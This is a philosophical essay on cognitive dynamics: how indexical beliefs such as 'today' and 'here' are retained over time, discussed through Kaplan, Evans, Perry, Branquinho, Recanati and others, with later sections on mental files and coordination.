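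Dokic (1996), in *The Dynamics of Deictic Thoughts*, shows that the obvious repair, excluding changes of mind, is circular. To change one's mind is to take a contrary attitude to the same content, so we have to know whether the content is the same before we can say whether anyone has changed their mind.

In Dokic's example, a guest meets Igor, a brilliant chess player, at a party and thinks "This man is a great chess player". The guest later decides, wrongly, that the man was Igor's twin Boris, and therefore not a great player. Then the guest meets Igor again and thinks "This man is a great chess player". At this second meeting the guest accepts a thought based on seeing Igor and rejects one based on remembering him, so by the criterion those two thoughts differ. But the criterion doesn't determine whether the thoughts at the two meetings had the same content. The guest may have had two different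 thoughts and changed from accepting to rejecting the first, or may have returned to the same thought without knowing it. Dokic prefers the second description.

Branquinho, in *On the Individuation of Fregean Propositions*, tries to extend the criterion by using token attitudes. T(x,a,m,p,t) means that person x has, at time t, the token attitude a, which is of type m and has content p. A token attitude can last, but it can't pass to another person or acquire a different content. Ret(x,a,m,p,t₁,t₂) means that x retains that attitude from t₁ to t₂. With t₂ no earlier than t₁, the principle is

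◇∃x∃a∃b∃m∃n∃t₁∃t₂ [T(x,a,m,p,t₁) ∧ T(x,b,n,q,t₂) ∧ Ant(m,n) ∧ Ret(x,a,m,p,t₁,t₂)] → p ≠ q.

Two contents differ if a rational person could take an attitude to one and later take a conflicting attitude to the other while still holding the first. Anna's change of mind is no longer a counterexample, because she had given up her Monday belief by the time she disbelieved its content. The principle also applies to cases like that of Jones, who points at Venus at dawn and judges "That is a planet". At dusk he points at Venus again, takes it for a star, and judges "That is not a planet". If he has kept his dawn belief all day, the two judgments have different contents.

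We then need to know what it takes to retain an attitude. Branquinho requires that the person not change their mind about the content in the meantime, and holds that remembering that p is enough to retain the belief that p, even if the person doesn't remember having had the belief. Remembering that p isn't necessary, though, because people can retain false beliefs, and nobody can remember that p if p is false. People can also be wrong about whether they have changed their minds. For example, someone who once believed that p and now suspends judgment may misremember having always suspended judgment.

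Branquinho admits that the principle is circular, since retaining an attitude involves retaining its content. He intends it for checking the verdicts of a theory of content, not for producing them. A further difficulty is that the principle adds nothing beyond the notion of retention. If Jones retains his dawn belief until dusk, then by Branquinho's own assumptions its content is still p. At dusk, then, he believes p and disbelieves q, and the stronger criterion for a single time already implies that p and q differ. Branquinho considers a derivation of this kind and regards it as harmless, like the extension of one mathematical result by another. Like the original, the new principle can show only that contents differ, so it could not show that Anna's belief on Thursday had the same content as Monday's.

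Philosophers disagree about what it takes to retain a belief. Gareth Evans held that someone who loses track of the days loses the belief they expressed with "today", while Branquinho thinks memory can preserve it. The two could therefore accept the same principle and agree on everything a person said and did, but still disagree about whether the principle applied.

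## Keeping the same thought as time and place change

Anna could hold her belief about the bakery in the same words all week because the notice named the month. Suppose the notice had said only "Closed today", and on Monday she had judged "The bakery is closed today". If she repeats that sentence on Tuesday, she is making a claim about Tuesday. Frege wrote in "The Thought" (1918) that anyone who wants to repeat what they said yesterday using the word "today" must replace it with "yesterday". He held that the thought stays the same, but the wording has to change because the day has changed. He took the same view of "here" and "there".

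Indexicals are words such as "today", "here" and "I", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) introduced the term "cognitive dynamics" for the study of how people keep, revise or lose beliefs as their situation changes. His central question, which Dokic quotes, was what it means to say that someone who sincerely asserted a sentence containing indexicals has or has not since changed their mind about it.

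### Character and content

Kaplan divided the meaning of an indexical into character and content. Its character is the rule for using it, which every competent speaker knows. Its content is what it contributes to what a speaker says on a particular occasion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Fred and Wilma say different things if each says "I am female", although "I" has the same character for both.

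A character takes us from a context to a content, so we can write it as a function. If c is a context and day(c) is the day on which it occurs, then

today(c) = day(c)
yesterday(c) = day(c) − 1.

Let d be the Monday on which Anna read the sign. On Monday, "today" refers to d. On Tuesday, day(c) is d + 1, so "yesterday" refers to d + 1 − 1, which is d. Anna has therefore expressed the same content using two different characters.

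For Kaplan, content is what a person believes, and character is how it strikes them. He took an argument for caring about character from the American philosopher John Perry. If Anna and Ben each think "A bear is about to attack me", they believe different things, but both curl up and keep still. If they both believe that a bear is about to attack Anna, they believe the same thing, but she curls up and he runs for help. Character is therefore the better guide to what people will do. In Kaplan's own example, he has lost track of the date, and on 27 March he might still hope to finish by 26 March without hoping to finish by yesterday.

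This distinction explains what Anna's two judgments have in common, but keeping a belief takes more than having the same content again. Anna forgot the notice and learned the news again from Ben, so she didn't keep her original belief. Kaplan saw this problem and considered the obvious remedy of requiring the person to make Frege's adjustment from "today" to "yesterday" themselves.

Kaplan objected to this remedy with the case of Rip Van Winkle, the character in Washington Irving's story who sleeps for twenty years and wakes up thinking he has slept for one night. Suppose Rip thought "Today is fine" on the day d when he fell asleep. On the day w when he wakes, he thinks "Yesterday was fine". By the rule above, his "yesterday" refers to w − 1, a day he slept through. If retaining the belief requires the right adjustment, Rip has lost it. Kaplan thought that this "seems strange" and left the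 problem open.

Branquinho (1998), in *The Problem of Cognitive Dynamics*, makes the problem more precise by asking separately whether being ready to accept "Yesterday was fine" is sufficient for keeping the belief and whether it is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because someone who has forgotten the day might accept the sentence on a friend's word. Someone might also accept the right sentence by accident. Jones, for example, might think "Today is fine" at 11:58 p.m. and three minutes later, not realising that midnight has passed, think "Yesterday was fine" about the day before that. Or he might believe in the afternoon that the day is fine, doubt it during a wet evening, and believe it again the next morning. Branquinho treats a token belief as a particular that can't stop existing and then start again, so Jones's belief the next morning is a new one of the same type.

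To test whether the readiness is necessary, Branquinho changes the midnight case slightly. Jones thinks "Today is fine" at 11:58 p.m. At 12:01 he has no clock and is unsure whether midnight has passed. He can't accept "Yesterday was fine", because for all he knows it is still the same day. Yet he seems to believe what he believed three minutes ago. This is a better test than Rip's case, because we can't attribute our reaction to the oddity of a twenty-year sleep.

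Perry accepted Kaplan's distinction and applied it to beliefs. A belief keeps its content while the person holds it under a series of characters, so Anna's belief survives the move from "today" to "yesterday". Bozickovic (2005), in *Do Characters Play a Cognitive Role?*, explains how Perry deals with Rip. Rip's attempt to update his belief fails because what he now believes under "yesterday" is about the wrong day. But he has backup characters. One is "that day", meaning the day he remembers. If his memories fade, he still has "that day", meaning the day he acquired this belief. In the abstract of *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters* (1997), Perry concludes that it is "remarkably easy" to retain a belief.

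Bozickovic objects that Rip has no reason to switch to a backup way of thinking of the day, because he doesn't know that "yesterday" now picks out the wrong one. Perry can reply that Rip did not need to switch, because on the evening he fell asleep he could already think of the day as the one he remembered. Bozickovic's other objection is harder to answer. Rip would be in the same state of mind whether he expressed his belief with "yesterday" or "that day", since to him the two mean the same thing. If so, the character doesn't make the belief the one it is, and we need to find out what does.

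### Keeping track of a day

Gareth Evans defended Frege's claim that the thought itself stays the same. He held that Anna thinks of Monday by keeping track of it as it recedes. Her "today" on Monday and her "yesterday" on Tuesday belong to one thought because both depend on the same continuing act of keeping track. Evans wrote that "we must run to keep still", meaning that thinkers have to keep adjusting to stay with the same thought.

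Evans supported this by arguing that nobody can think "It is raining now" without being disposed to think, a little later, "It was raining a moment ago". Bradley (2013), in *Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time*, offers a real-life counterexample. A virus damaged Clive Wearing's brain in 1985 and left him with a memory of less than five minutes. If someone tells Wearing that it is raining, he believes it and will repeat it when asked, but he cannot believe later in the day that it rained that morning. Bradley adds that Evans's conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true. If human psychology made it impossible to fear a thing without later coming to hate it, fear and hatred would still be two attitudes.

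Evans accepted that Rip has lost his belief. A man who loses track of an object cannot keep his original beliefs about it, and Evans thought it no stranger to say the same about losing track of time. On his view, Rip only has the illusion of having kept his belief. That may be acceptable for a man who has missed twenty years, but the same reasoning applies to Jones at 12:01. We would have to say that Jones lost a belief about the weather by wondering what time it was, and perhaps that he could regain it by finding a clock.

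Dokic considers whether someone can get such a thought back. A man thinks "Today is fine" on Monday. On Tuesday morning he comes to believe, wrongly, that someone drugged him and that he has slept for a week. Later that day he finds out that he slept for only one night. Dokic argues that if the man can then think Monday's thought again, we have to describe the morning as an interruption in a single exercise of keeping track, rather than a gap between two. This also helps Evans with Jones, but to tell whether two thoughts are the same, we now have to know whether they belong to the same exercise of an ability.

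### Remembering a day

Branquinho thinks memory can preserve the belief when tracking fails. On Monday, Anna could have expressed her judgment as "The bakery is closed this day", thinking of the day as the one she was living through. On Tuesday she can think "The bakery was closed that day", using her memory to pick out the day. She doesn't need to know that it was yesterday. Jones, too, can think "That day was fine" (or "is fine", if midnight hasn't come) without knowing whether midnight has passed.

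Branquinho still accepts that a person must keep track of the days to re-express a "today" belief with a word like "yesterday", but he denies that this is the only way to keep the belief. He also doubts Evans's claim that the way of thinking stays the same, since perceiving a day and remembering it seem to be two ways of thinking of it. He therefore prefers to limit the belief's content to the day and the property. The ways of thinking are then not part of the content, but they help determine whether someone has retained the belief, because the earlier and later ones must be suitably related.

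Nobody can remember that a day was fine if it wasn't. Branquinho answers that people remember things as well as facts. If d was actually a foul day, Rip can still remember the day itself and go on wrongly thinking that it was fine.

Branquinho is surprisingly cautious about Rip. He suspects that Evans is right about someone who systematically loses track of time, and that such a person might be unable to form "today" beliefs at all. But Irving's Rip lost track of time only once. He knew what "today" meant when he fell asleep, and he remembers that day. By Branquinho's own principle that remembering something is enough for continuing to believe it, Rip has kept his belief. Branquinho says that an amnesiac, by contrast, could hardly keep such beliefs.

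### Splitting an indexical into two parts

If Anna thinks of Monday in two different ways on two days, something has to explain why what she believed in the first way carries over to the second. Prosser (2005), in *Cognitive Dynamics and Indexicals*, uses this to argue for something close to Evans's view. Suppose Smith believes that Cicero was a great orator. Unless Smith forgets or has a change of mind, this belief will persist, but Smith will not come to believe that Tully was a great orator without also believing that Cicero was Tully. Prosser argues that without a belief linking two ways of thinking, a predicate stays with the one to which the thinker first attached it.

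Suppose Smith thinks "Jones fell in love while standing here", walks away while keeping track of the place, and then thinks "Jones fell in love while standing there". Smith can't have relied on the premise that here is there, because by the time the place is "there" it is no longer "here". Smith could reason that the place called "here" earlier is the one called "there" now. But that reasoning takes time, and it would probably use "there" at several slightly different moments, so those uses would need linking in turn. At some point, Smith must simply go on thinking of the place in the same way. Smith can do this without watching the place, just as people who have seen a target up to twenty metres away can walk to it blindfolded very precisely.

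So far this favours Frege and Evans. But "It is raining now" gives Smith a reason to take an umbrella, while "It was raining earlier" does not. Evans pointed out that nobody can have both thoughts at once, so nobody can take conflicting attitudes to them at the same time. Prosser rightly finds this inadequate, because it doesn't explain the difference in what Smith does.

Prosser's solution is that one part of the thought stays and another part changes. Imagine that Smith is afraid of white sheep but not of black ones, and is watching a black sheep that slowly turns white. Smith first thinks "That black sheep can run fast" and later "That white sheep can run fast", and then runs away. The element "that" has kept Smith thinking of the same animal in the same way throughout, while "black" has given way to "white". Prosser suggests that indexicals have the same structure, although they look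 like single words. On one way of spelling this out, Anna's two judgments are

Suppose someone believes on Monday that the bakery is closed that day. She thinks of the day as present. On Tuesday, she thinks of the same day as one day past and still believes that the bakery was closed on it. Her two thoughts are about the same day and attribute the same thing to it, but they differ in how they place that day relative to the present.

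Here only part of the thought persists, which Prosser calls the weak dynamic view. Other philosophers of language would split Monday's judgment into two beliefs, that this day is present and that the bakery is closed on it. The second belief persists in full, which gives the strong dynamic view of Frege and Evans. Prosser leaves the choice open.

The argument works best for places and for short stretches of time. Prosser admits in a note that "today" and "yesterday" may be a special case, in which people sometimes have to work out that they are thinking of the same day. That seems right, since most people don't keep track of when midnight passes. Prosser doesn't discuss Rip, but holds that a thinker loses this way of thinking only after losing track and having no backup way to identify what he was thinking of. Rip's memory looks like a backup. If it is, he still thinks of d as "that", correctly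 believes that it was fine, and wrongly believes that it was one day ago.

### Taking the day to be the same

Bozickovic reaches a similar verdict without giving indexicals a hidden structure. His *Retention and Meaning* (2018) begins with a dilemma about what Rip believes when he thinks "Yesterday was fine". If he believes that the day before he woke was fine, he has forgotten about d, which is implausible. If he believes that d was fine, the linguistic meaning of "yesterday" doesn't shape how he is thinking of it. Bozickovic chooses the latter. (In his 2005 paper he had allowed that Evans might be right about Rip.)

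According to Bozickovic, a person thinks of a day in the same way for as long as they take it to be the same day. Soutif and Márquez Sosa explain that the person must take this for granted rather than judge it to be so. The day must also be the only causal source of the belief. Being the present day or the previous day is just another property that a person believes the day to have, like being the day they drank a martini by the river. Anna updates this property correctly, Rip doesn't, and Jones drops it for the moment, but all three keep their beliefs.

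A drawback of this account is that Rip's words and his thought are about different days. Such a mismatch is common in slips of the tongue, but Rip means to say "yesterday". Valente (2022), in *A dinâmica cognitiva do pensamento indexical* ("The cognitive dynamics of indexical thought"), regards the mismatch as a serious problem and describes a case in which Bozickovic's conditions give no clear answer. At ten in the evening on 19 August, Alice says "Today is very cold". An hour later, she wrongly believes that midnight has passed. The air has turned warm, and she says "Today is not very cold", meaning to contrast the 20th with the 19th. She isn't contradicting herself, so her second thought shouldn't be about the 19th. But the 20th hasn't happened yet, so it can't be the causal source of that thought.

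Soutif and Márquez Sosa object instead that Rip doesn't know where the day lies in time. They argue that to think about a past day, a person must be able to relate "yesterday" and "today" to a public calendar. If Rip had agreed to meet friends for a picnic the next day provided the weather held, he would set off on waking and find no one there. They allow that he may have kept his belief in some sense, but deny that he is thinking the same thought. The calendar requirement seems too demanding. Many people remember that it rained on a particular childhood holiday but could not say within two years when it was. They would be bad at planning around that date, but there is no obvious reason to deny that they can think about the day.

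### Retention without indexicals

Valente rejects the assumption, shared by all the proposals so far, that a person can retain one indexical belief in the form of another. On Valente's view, a person can keep a "today" belief only by converting it into a memory, which they would express with "that day" and which lacks the original belief's indexical element. Branquinho treated memory as sufficient for retention, and Valente treats it as necessary too.

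Valente's reason is that nobody can be certain of having kept track of time, so it is always an open question whether today's "yesterday" refers to the same day as yesterday's "today". A memory cannot come apart from its source in this way. Valente compares it to a name that someone introduces for whoever the people across the room are gossiping about. If the name refers to anybody, it refers to the person they are gossiping about, because it takes its reference from them. Similarly, "that day" takes its reference from the thought that gave rise to the memory. (Beliefs about oneself are an exception. People can lose track of the date, but nobody has to keep track of who "I" refers to from one day to the next.)

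This handles Rip neatly. He keeps his belief as "That day was fine", and "Yesterday was fine" expresses a further and mistaken thought. The ordinary case becomes more complicated. Suppose that Anna remembers on Tuesday that the bakery was closed, knows that yesterday was Ben's day off, and concludes that the bakery was closed on Ben's day off. Valente has to say that she relied on an unstated premise:

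1. The bakery was closed that day.
2. Yesterday was Ben's day off.
3. That day was yesterday.
4. So the bakery was closed on Ben's day off.

Anna can at least think the third premise, unlike "today is yesterday". But Valente's argument that the premise is needed is weak. Anna may have kept track even if she can't rule out having lost it. As Prosser points out, keeping track of something does not require being certain of having done so.

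| Account | What lasts | Anna's belief on Tuesday | Rip's belief on waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Perry | The content, under changing characters | Kept | Kept; Perry adds backups such as "that day" |
| Evans | One thought, through keeping track | Kept | Lost, though Rip thinks he has it |
| Branquinho | The content, under suitably related ways of thinking | Kept | Kept if he remembers the day, with some hesitation |
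| Prosser | The part of the thought that picks out the day | Probably kept | Probably kept, if memory is a backup |
| Bozickovic | The way of thinking, while the person takes the day to be the same | Kept | Kept |
| Valente | A memory of the day | Kept as "that day", not as "yesterday" | Kept as "that day" |

Anna's case doesn't help us choose between these accounts, because she both remembers Monday and knows where it lies in time. Rip and Jones each remember a day without knowing when it was. Jones's case makes it hard to accept that keeping a belief requires both memory and this knowledge, so the accounts that rely on memory seem better than Evans's. Those accounts also explain why someone who forgets the day doesn't keep the belief, even if they later accept the correct sentence because a friend tells them.

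### Contents that are true at a time

All these accounts assume that what Anna believes about Monday is either always true or always false. Faria (2021), in *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability*, calls this assumption eternalism. The rival view, temporalism, is older and holds that some contents are true at one time and false at another. The Stoics thought "Dion is walking" expressed something complete, which becomes true when Dion starts walking and false when he stops.

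David Lewis's version of 1979 is the most influential modern one. The previous section described contents as sets of possible worlds. Lewis divided the possibilities more finely, by person and time as well as by world. To believe something is then to ascribe a property to oneself, such as the property of being in a world, and at a time, at which it is raining. If w is a world, x a person and t a time, we can write two of these contents as

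The content of "Today is Monday" can be written as the set of triples ⟨w, x, t⟩, each made up of a world, an individual and a time, where t falls on a Monday. The content of "Yesterday was Monday" is the set of triples where the day before t is a Monday.

This view explains why indexical beliefs matter so much to what people do, because the content places the believer in time. It also needs only one kind of content, whereas Kaplan and Perry need both contents and characters.

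Bradley argues that Lewis's theory leaves no belief for anyone to retain. The two sets above have no members in common, so someone who thinks "Today is Monday" on Monday and "Yesterday was Monday" on Tuesday has replaced one belief with another. But surely nobody changes their mind just because the clock strikes midnight. Tense raises the same problem, since "Frege is writing" and "Frege was writing" also ascribe different properties to the believer. Bradley compares the pair about Monday with "Snow is white" and "London is in England", which are both true and have different senses. Lewis's theory relates the two beliefs about Monday no more closely than this, so it misses what makes them one belief.

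Lewis replied to a similar argument about what people say. He thought that if one person says "Today is Monday" and another says "Yesterday was Monday" a day later, they have said the same thing in one sense and different things in another, and that both senses are legitimate. Bradley accepts this for two people but thinks that one person on successive days clearly has the same belief, because denying it would imply that the person had changed their mind.

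That last step needs more argument, because someone who learns or forgets a fact has different beliefs afterwards without having changed their mind. Lewis could also say that Tuesday's state continues Monday's although its content is new, just as a clock's reading at noon continues from its reading at eleven. Bradley grants that Lewis's theory could be given an account of retention, but replies that the theory would then lose the simplicity that was its main attraction.

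The temporalist needs some such addition. Suppose Anna believes in March that the bakery is closed, and by May it has reopened. If she still has a belief with the same temporal content, she is now wrong, even if she was right about March. If she now believes instead that the bakery was closed, her belief has a new content. Mark Richard raised a problem of this kind for temporalism in 1981. Faria thinks nobody can solve it but defends temporalism anyway. He concludes that creatures like us are bound to lose some contents as time passes.

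Bradley has a further argument, from the way in which evidence should change beliefs. According to the standard rule, called conditionalization, someone who learns E and nothing else should change their degree of belief in H so that

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E).

For instance, if Anna is 90 per cent confident that it will rain given that she hears thunder, she should be 90 per cent confident of rain once she hears it. But someone watching a clock at midnight has to stop thinking "Today is Monday" without learning anything they were unsure of. Bradley calls this second kind of change mutation. On Perry's theory, evidence changes the content of a person's beliefs, and the passage of time changes only the role, or character, under which they hold it. Each kind of change therefore affects a different component of belief, whereas Lewis has to apply the rules for both to one kind of object. This division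 fails if, as Bradley acknowledges several philosophers think, the passage of time alone can sometimes make it rational to change one's confidence in a content.

Bradley's own criterion is that two sentences express the same belief if they have the same content and the role of one has correctly mutated into the role of the other. He adds "correctly" to exclude people who have lost track of time, because he finds it unclear whether Rip Van Winkle retains his belief. The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so it leaves Rip's case open.

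### Whether there is one right way to count

Some philosophers reject the question these theories try to answer. Following Charles Travis, Soutif and Márquez Sosa hold that how many thoughts a person has depends on the occasion and on what the person is trying to do. They imagine a woman who knows that a ship, the *Enterprise*, has been cut into two unequal parts. She takes the bow and the stern to belong to one ship, but she accepts "This ship weighs x pounds" while pointing at the bow and rejects it while pointing at the stern. They say it is more reasonable to count two thoughts if she is planning to sail to Europe, and one if she wants to move the ship from New York to California.

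In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, they apply this to cognitive dynamics. They object that Kaplan's problem presupposes a principled way of counting indexical thoughts over time, and offer a local answer instead. Thoughts on two occasions are one thought if the thinker understands the occasions as parts of a single rational plan. Suppose Anna is keeping a record of the days the bakery closes. Her "closed today" on Monday and "closed yesterday" on Tuesday would then be one thought. If she only wanted bread on Monday, and on Tuesday is explaining to Ben why there is no toast, they might be two.

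Someone who believes in a single right count can dispute the ship example. When the woman talks about weight, she seems to mean this half and that half, and two thoughts about two objects are to be expected on any theory. They can also say that "the same thought" is ambiguous, as "the same belief" was in Anna's first week. Monday's and Tuesday's judgments have the same content if content consists of a day and a property, and different contents if Lewis is right. Once we have chosen a theory of content, Anna's plans make no difference. A follower of Travis would answer that we choose the theory for a purpose too. That is fair, but the choice of theory then depends on our purposes, not Anna's.

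The appeal to plans may also be circular. Anna can carry out on Tuesday a plan she made on Monday only if she still has the same intention and is still thinking of the same day. We therefore need to know what she has retained before we can say that the two occasions belong to one plan.

Travis does not think that every way of counting thoughts is acceptable. In a passage that Soutif and Márquez Sosa quote, he describes two opposing pressures on how we count. We need to be able to share thoughts, which favours counting fewer of them, while the needs of proof favour finer distinctions. Soutif and Márquez Sosa themselves set a general condition when they require Rip to have an adequate idea of the day. They reply that a requirement can be general even if it is met in different ways on different occasions. Their opponents can say the same about memory. Whatever Jones is planning at one minute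 past midnight, he can't still hold his belief about the day's weather if he has forgotten the day completely.

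## How thoughts about one object are linked over time

A day's place in the calendar doesn't change while a thinker tries to keep track of it. But people move and change their clothes, so a thinker can watch a man all evening and still lose track of him.

Suppose Anna is watching strangers at a party. Early on she thinks, "That man by the bar telling stories is French." Near midnight she thinks, "That man on the balcony looking tired is French." Both thoughts are about the same man, but she may have held one belief all evening or formed a second. Goodman and Gray use a case like this in *Mental Filing, Continued…* to explain a problem that John Perry raised in 1980.

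Anna could have two different beliefs about the same man. For example, she might lose sight of him for an hour, hear a French accent on the balcony and conclude that there is a second Frenchman at the party.

She also doesn't need a description that fits him all evening. She may have kept track of him even though he has left the bar and stopped telling stories. A lasting description wouldn't be enough either. If she thought of him as the man in the grey suit, forgot him completely, and then noticed a man in a grey suit and took him to be French, her belief would be new even though the man and the description were the same.

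Perry's solution was that Anna's later belief continues her earlier one if an unbroken causal path in her mind leads from her first sight of the man to the later belief. He wrote that this "path in the mind plays the role of an object in the world". A series of mental states, each producing the next, links the bar to the balcony in Anna's mind, as the man himself does in the room.

The causal path from the earlier belief to the later one must be of the right kind. Suppose the storyteller made Anna homesick for Paris, and her homesickness made her think that a stranger on the balcony looked French. Her first belief would have helped cause the second, but she would not have gone on believing the same thing. Perry described the right kind of path as maintaining a single mental file.

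### What a mental file contains

A mental file is a supposed mental representation that gathers what a thinker takes to be information about one object. The philosopher François Recanati has developed the idea in most detail, and Goodman and Gray's *Mental Filing* sets out his version. Anna's file on the man contains predicates such as "is French" and "is wearing a tie", each of which corresponds to something she believes about him. She could remove "is wearing a tie" and add "looks tired", or even replace every predicate, and still have the same file. Two different files can also contain exactly the same predicates.

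Anna's file is about the man because of how she is connected to him, and it would still be about him if every predicate in it were false. In *Conversation with François Recanati* (Belleri and Palmira 2014), Recanati says that we think about objects through "epistemically rewarding relations", which open a channel for information between the mind and the object. Seeing the man, remembering him and knowing his name are all such relations. Knowing his name counts because Anna can then learn about him from what people say. The file refers to whatever Anna is connected to by the relation that governs it. If someone wrongly tells Anna that the man is a dentist, she has a false belief about him rather than a true one about some dentist.

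Files are meant to explain a common kind of inference:

a is French.
a is tired.
So someone is both French and tired.

Anna doesn't need a further premise that the man in the first line is the man in the second. The philosopher John Campbell called reasoning without such a premise "trading on identity". If she needed one, it would contain two more thoughts about the man, and she would need further premises to connect those to her original thoughts. According to Recanati, she may trade on identity when both predicates are in one file. If she has two files and learns that the storyteller is the man on the balcony, she has to link them. She will sometimes then merge them, as the review of Recanati's *Mental Files* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.

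The day after the party, Anna remembers the man but can no longer see him. Recanati classifies files by the relation that governs them, so he holds that she has converted her perceptual file into a memory file, which takes over the information. If she meets the man a week later and recognises him, she converts the memory file into a more inclusive one that draws on both memory and sight.

Andrea Onofri, in *Mental Files and Rational Inferences* (2015), objects that no single notion of a file can do everything Recanati wants. Someone who sees and touches a glass could wonder whether the yellow glass they see is the cold glass they feel, which requires two files. Normally, though, they simply infer that something is both yellow and cold, which requires one file. Recanati can say that the two files are "the same" in the loose sense that one converts into another. But then the inference is rational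 because of the conversion, not because the files are the same.

In *Cognitive Dynamics*, Recanati (2015) replies that the old file plays no part in the inference. Suppose Anna remembers the man as clean-shaven and then meets him when he has a beard.

1. Before the meeting: That man (memory file) was clean-shaven.
2. She recognises him and converts the memory file into an inclusive file.
3. After the meeting: That man (inclusive file) was clean-shaven.
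4. That man (inclusive file) has a beard.
5. So someone who was clean-shaven has a beard.

She draws the conclusion from lines 3 and 4, which involve the same file in the strict sense. She can now access the thought in line 1 only in its updated form.

Recanati explains changes of mind in the same way. In an example from the philosopher Dilip Ninan, a traveller looks at her watch and thinks, "It's one o'clock now." Later she thinks, "It wasn't one o'clock then; I forgot to change my watch after the flight." Her two thoughts involve different files, one for the present time and one for a past time, but she has plainly changed her mind. According to Recanati, she first converts her original thought into "It was one o'clock then" and then rejects that.

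This answers Onofri about the inference, because the whole inference happens after the conversion. But it means that sameness of file explains only the links between thoughts held at the same time. Conversion still explains the links between thoughts held at different times, such as the traveller's.

Prosser (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Mental Files*, prefers to posit a single file that persists when the thinker's relation to the object changes. He sees no more reason to posit a new file each time than to say that painting a table creates a new table. He treats a change from "here" to "there" as a change in what the file contains, in line with his earlier view of indexicals. This view is simpler, but it requires an account of what makes the later file the same as the earlier one.

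### Splitting and merging

The Anna who leaves the party is identical with the Anna who arrived, but Recanati uses a case of splitting to show that a later file is not always identical with the earlier one. Someone sees a vase and opens a perceptual file on it, DEM₁. The vase disintegrates, but the person has taken a drug and hallucinates that it is still there, so the file stays open. Later, the person begins to wonder whether the thing they remember seeing at the start is the thing they seem to see now.

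To wonder this they need two files. One is a memory file, MEM, for the thing they saw at the start. The other is a new perceptual file, DEM₂, for the thing that now seems to be in front of them. Both come from DEM₁, and Recanati thinks that each continues it as much as the other does. If continuing a file meant being identical with it, we could argue:

DEM₁ = MEM
DEM₁ = DEM₂
So MEM = DEM₂.

The conclusion is false, because nobody can have this doubt using only one file. Identity is transitive, so the relation between a file and what continues it cannot be identity.

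One could object that MEM has the better claim. It refers to the vase, as DEM₁ did at first, while DEM₂ refers to nothing. Recanati considers this, and distinguishes two ways in which a pair of files can be bound to refer to the same thing:

- *Strong:* if either file refers to an object, the other refers to it too.
- *Weak:* if both files refer, they refer to the same object.

The strong relation is transitive, so it could be the basis for a kind of identity, but Recanati doubts that it ever holds over time. The file DEM₁ referred to the vase at first and to nothing later, so even two uses of the same file are linked only weakly. Converting "today" into "yesterday" seems safer, but it is reliable only for thinkers who keep track of time, which Rip Van Winkle did not. Recanati says the issue is far from settled.

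The weak relation isn't transitive. Suppose there are two Frenchmen at the party, and Anna has a file on each. She wrongly decides that they are one man and merges the files. If her confusion means that the merged file refers to nobody, it satisfies the weak condition with each original, because the merged file and the original never both refer. But the originals don't satisfy the condition with each other, because they refer to different men.

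Prosser's main case is merging, which can happen without drugs or mistakes. Someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus may merge two files into one, with the predicates of both. If the merged file were identical with each of the originals, there would have been only one file all along, and the thinker could not have been ignorant that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Prosser is less sure about splitting. Suppose you came to believe that the UK's capital and its most populous city were different places, and divided what you knew about London between two files. Neither file would get everything in the original, so it isn't clear that either would continue it.

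The same difficulty arises for people. If a person could divide into two, each with all the original's memories and character, the two could not both be identical with the original, because they would not be identical with each other. Some philosophers respond with a stage theory, on which a lasting thing has a different stage at each moment. The thing counts as having existed an hour ago if a suitably related stage existed then. One stage can have two suitably related successors that are not suitably related to each other. Prosser and Recanati both adopt this view of files. It resolves the logical difficulty, but we still need to explain what makes two stages suitably related, and that explanation might make the files unnecessary.

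### Filing without files

Goodman and Gray argue that we should keep the activity of filing but treat files as a metaphor, partly because it is hard to say what a file contains if we take the word literally.

Suppose Anna believes that the Frenchman admires the hostess. She might store "admires the hostess" in her file on him, "the Frenchman admires her" in her file on the hostess, or both. The account is also circular, because her belief that he is French consists in her file's containing a predicate, but the file is part of that belief, since she uses it to think of him. Desires are also hard to fit in. If Anna wants to talk to the Frenchman, believes that he is on the balcony and goes there, she trades on the identity of the man in her desire and the man in her belief. Yet the predicates in her file are supposed to correspond to what she believes, so the file has no place for what she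 wants.

Defenders of files can answer each puzzle by adding to the theory. They can give a file separate compartments for beliefs and desires, or let a relational belief appear in two files. Tałasiewicz suggests that a relational belief might be in only one file, depending on how important it is to the thinker's conception of each person. Goodman and Gray think this is the right sort of proposal, but they point out that Tałasiewicz gives no evidence for it. If people stored a belief in two places, an injury might destroy one copy and spare the other, but philosophers who believe in files don't look for effects like this.

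Another defence is that something in the head must cause a person to put pieces of information together, and that files do this. Goodman and Gray accept that some organisation in the mind makes filing possible. They object only that no one has given us a reason to think it consists of bundles of predicates, and they complain that Clarke, who defends files, sometimes argues only that the organisation exists. Whether files exist is then still an open empirical question, which seems right, since the puzzles show only that the theory is awkward.

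Goodman and Gray replace sameness of file with coordination, the relation between two thoughts that entitles a thinker to take for granted that they are about the same object. They explain it with a filing cabinet in which cards in the same drawer carry information about the same person. If a clerk swapped the entire contents of the top and bottom drawers, the cabinet would represent exactly what it did before, because it matters which cards are together but not which drawer they are in.

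We therefore cannot work out whether two thoughts are coordinated from the content of each taken separately. Goodman and Gray compare coordination to playing chess against someone. We could have a full account of Smith's game that left out Jones, and a full account of Jones's that left out Smith, and still not know whether they were playing each other. Frege, by contrast, would say that two thoughts are coordinated because they have the same sense.

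Two thoughts are coordinated only if the thinker is disposed to trade on the identity of their object when there is a reason to. Suppose a birdwatcher sees that a bird has a yellow bill and then, still watching it, that it has a graduated tail, one whose outer feathers are shorter. If she then asked herself whether any birds have both features and decided that she couldn't say, that would be strong evidence that her two beliefs about the bird were not coordinated.

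The disposition isn't enough. A creature might sort incoming information at random and then combine whatever ended up together. Now and then it would combine two facts about one bird and reach a true conclusion, but only by luck, so its inferences would not be rational. Goodman and Gray therefore also require a connection with reliable tracking. If *a* and *b* are two representations of an object, they are coordinated only if

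- the thinker is disposed to trade on identity between *a* and *b*; and
- there is an epistemically rewarding relation R such that, other things being equal, the thinker would trade on identity between any new representation that R delivers and both *a* and *b*.

The relation R need not have produced *a* or *b*. Anna may have seen that the man was tired and heard from the hostess that he was French. The two beliefs can be coordinated as long as she would now connect anything new she sees him do with both of them.

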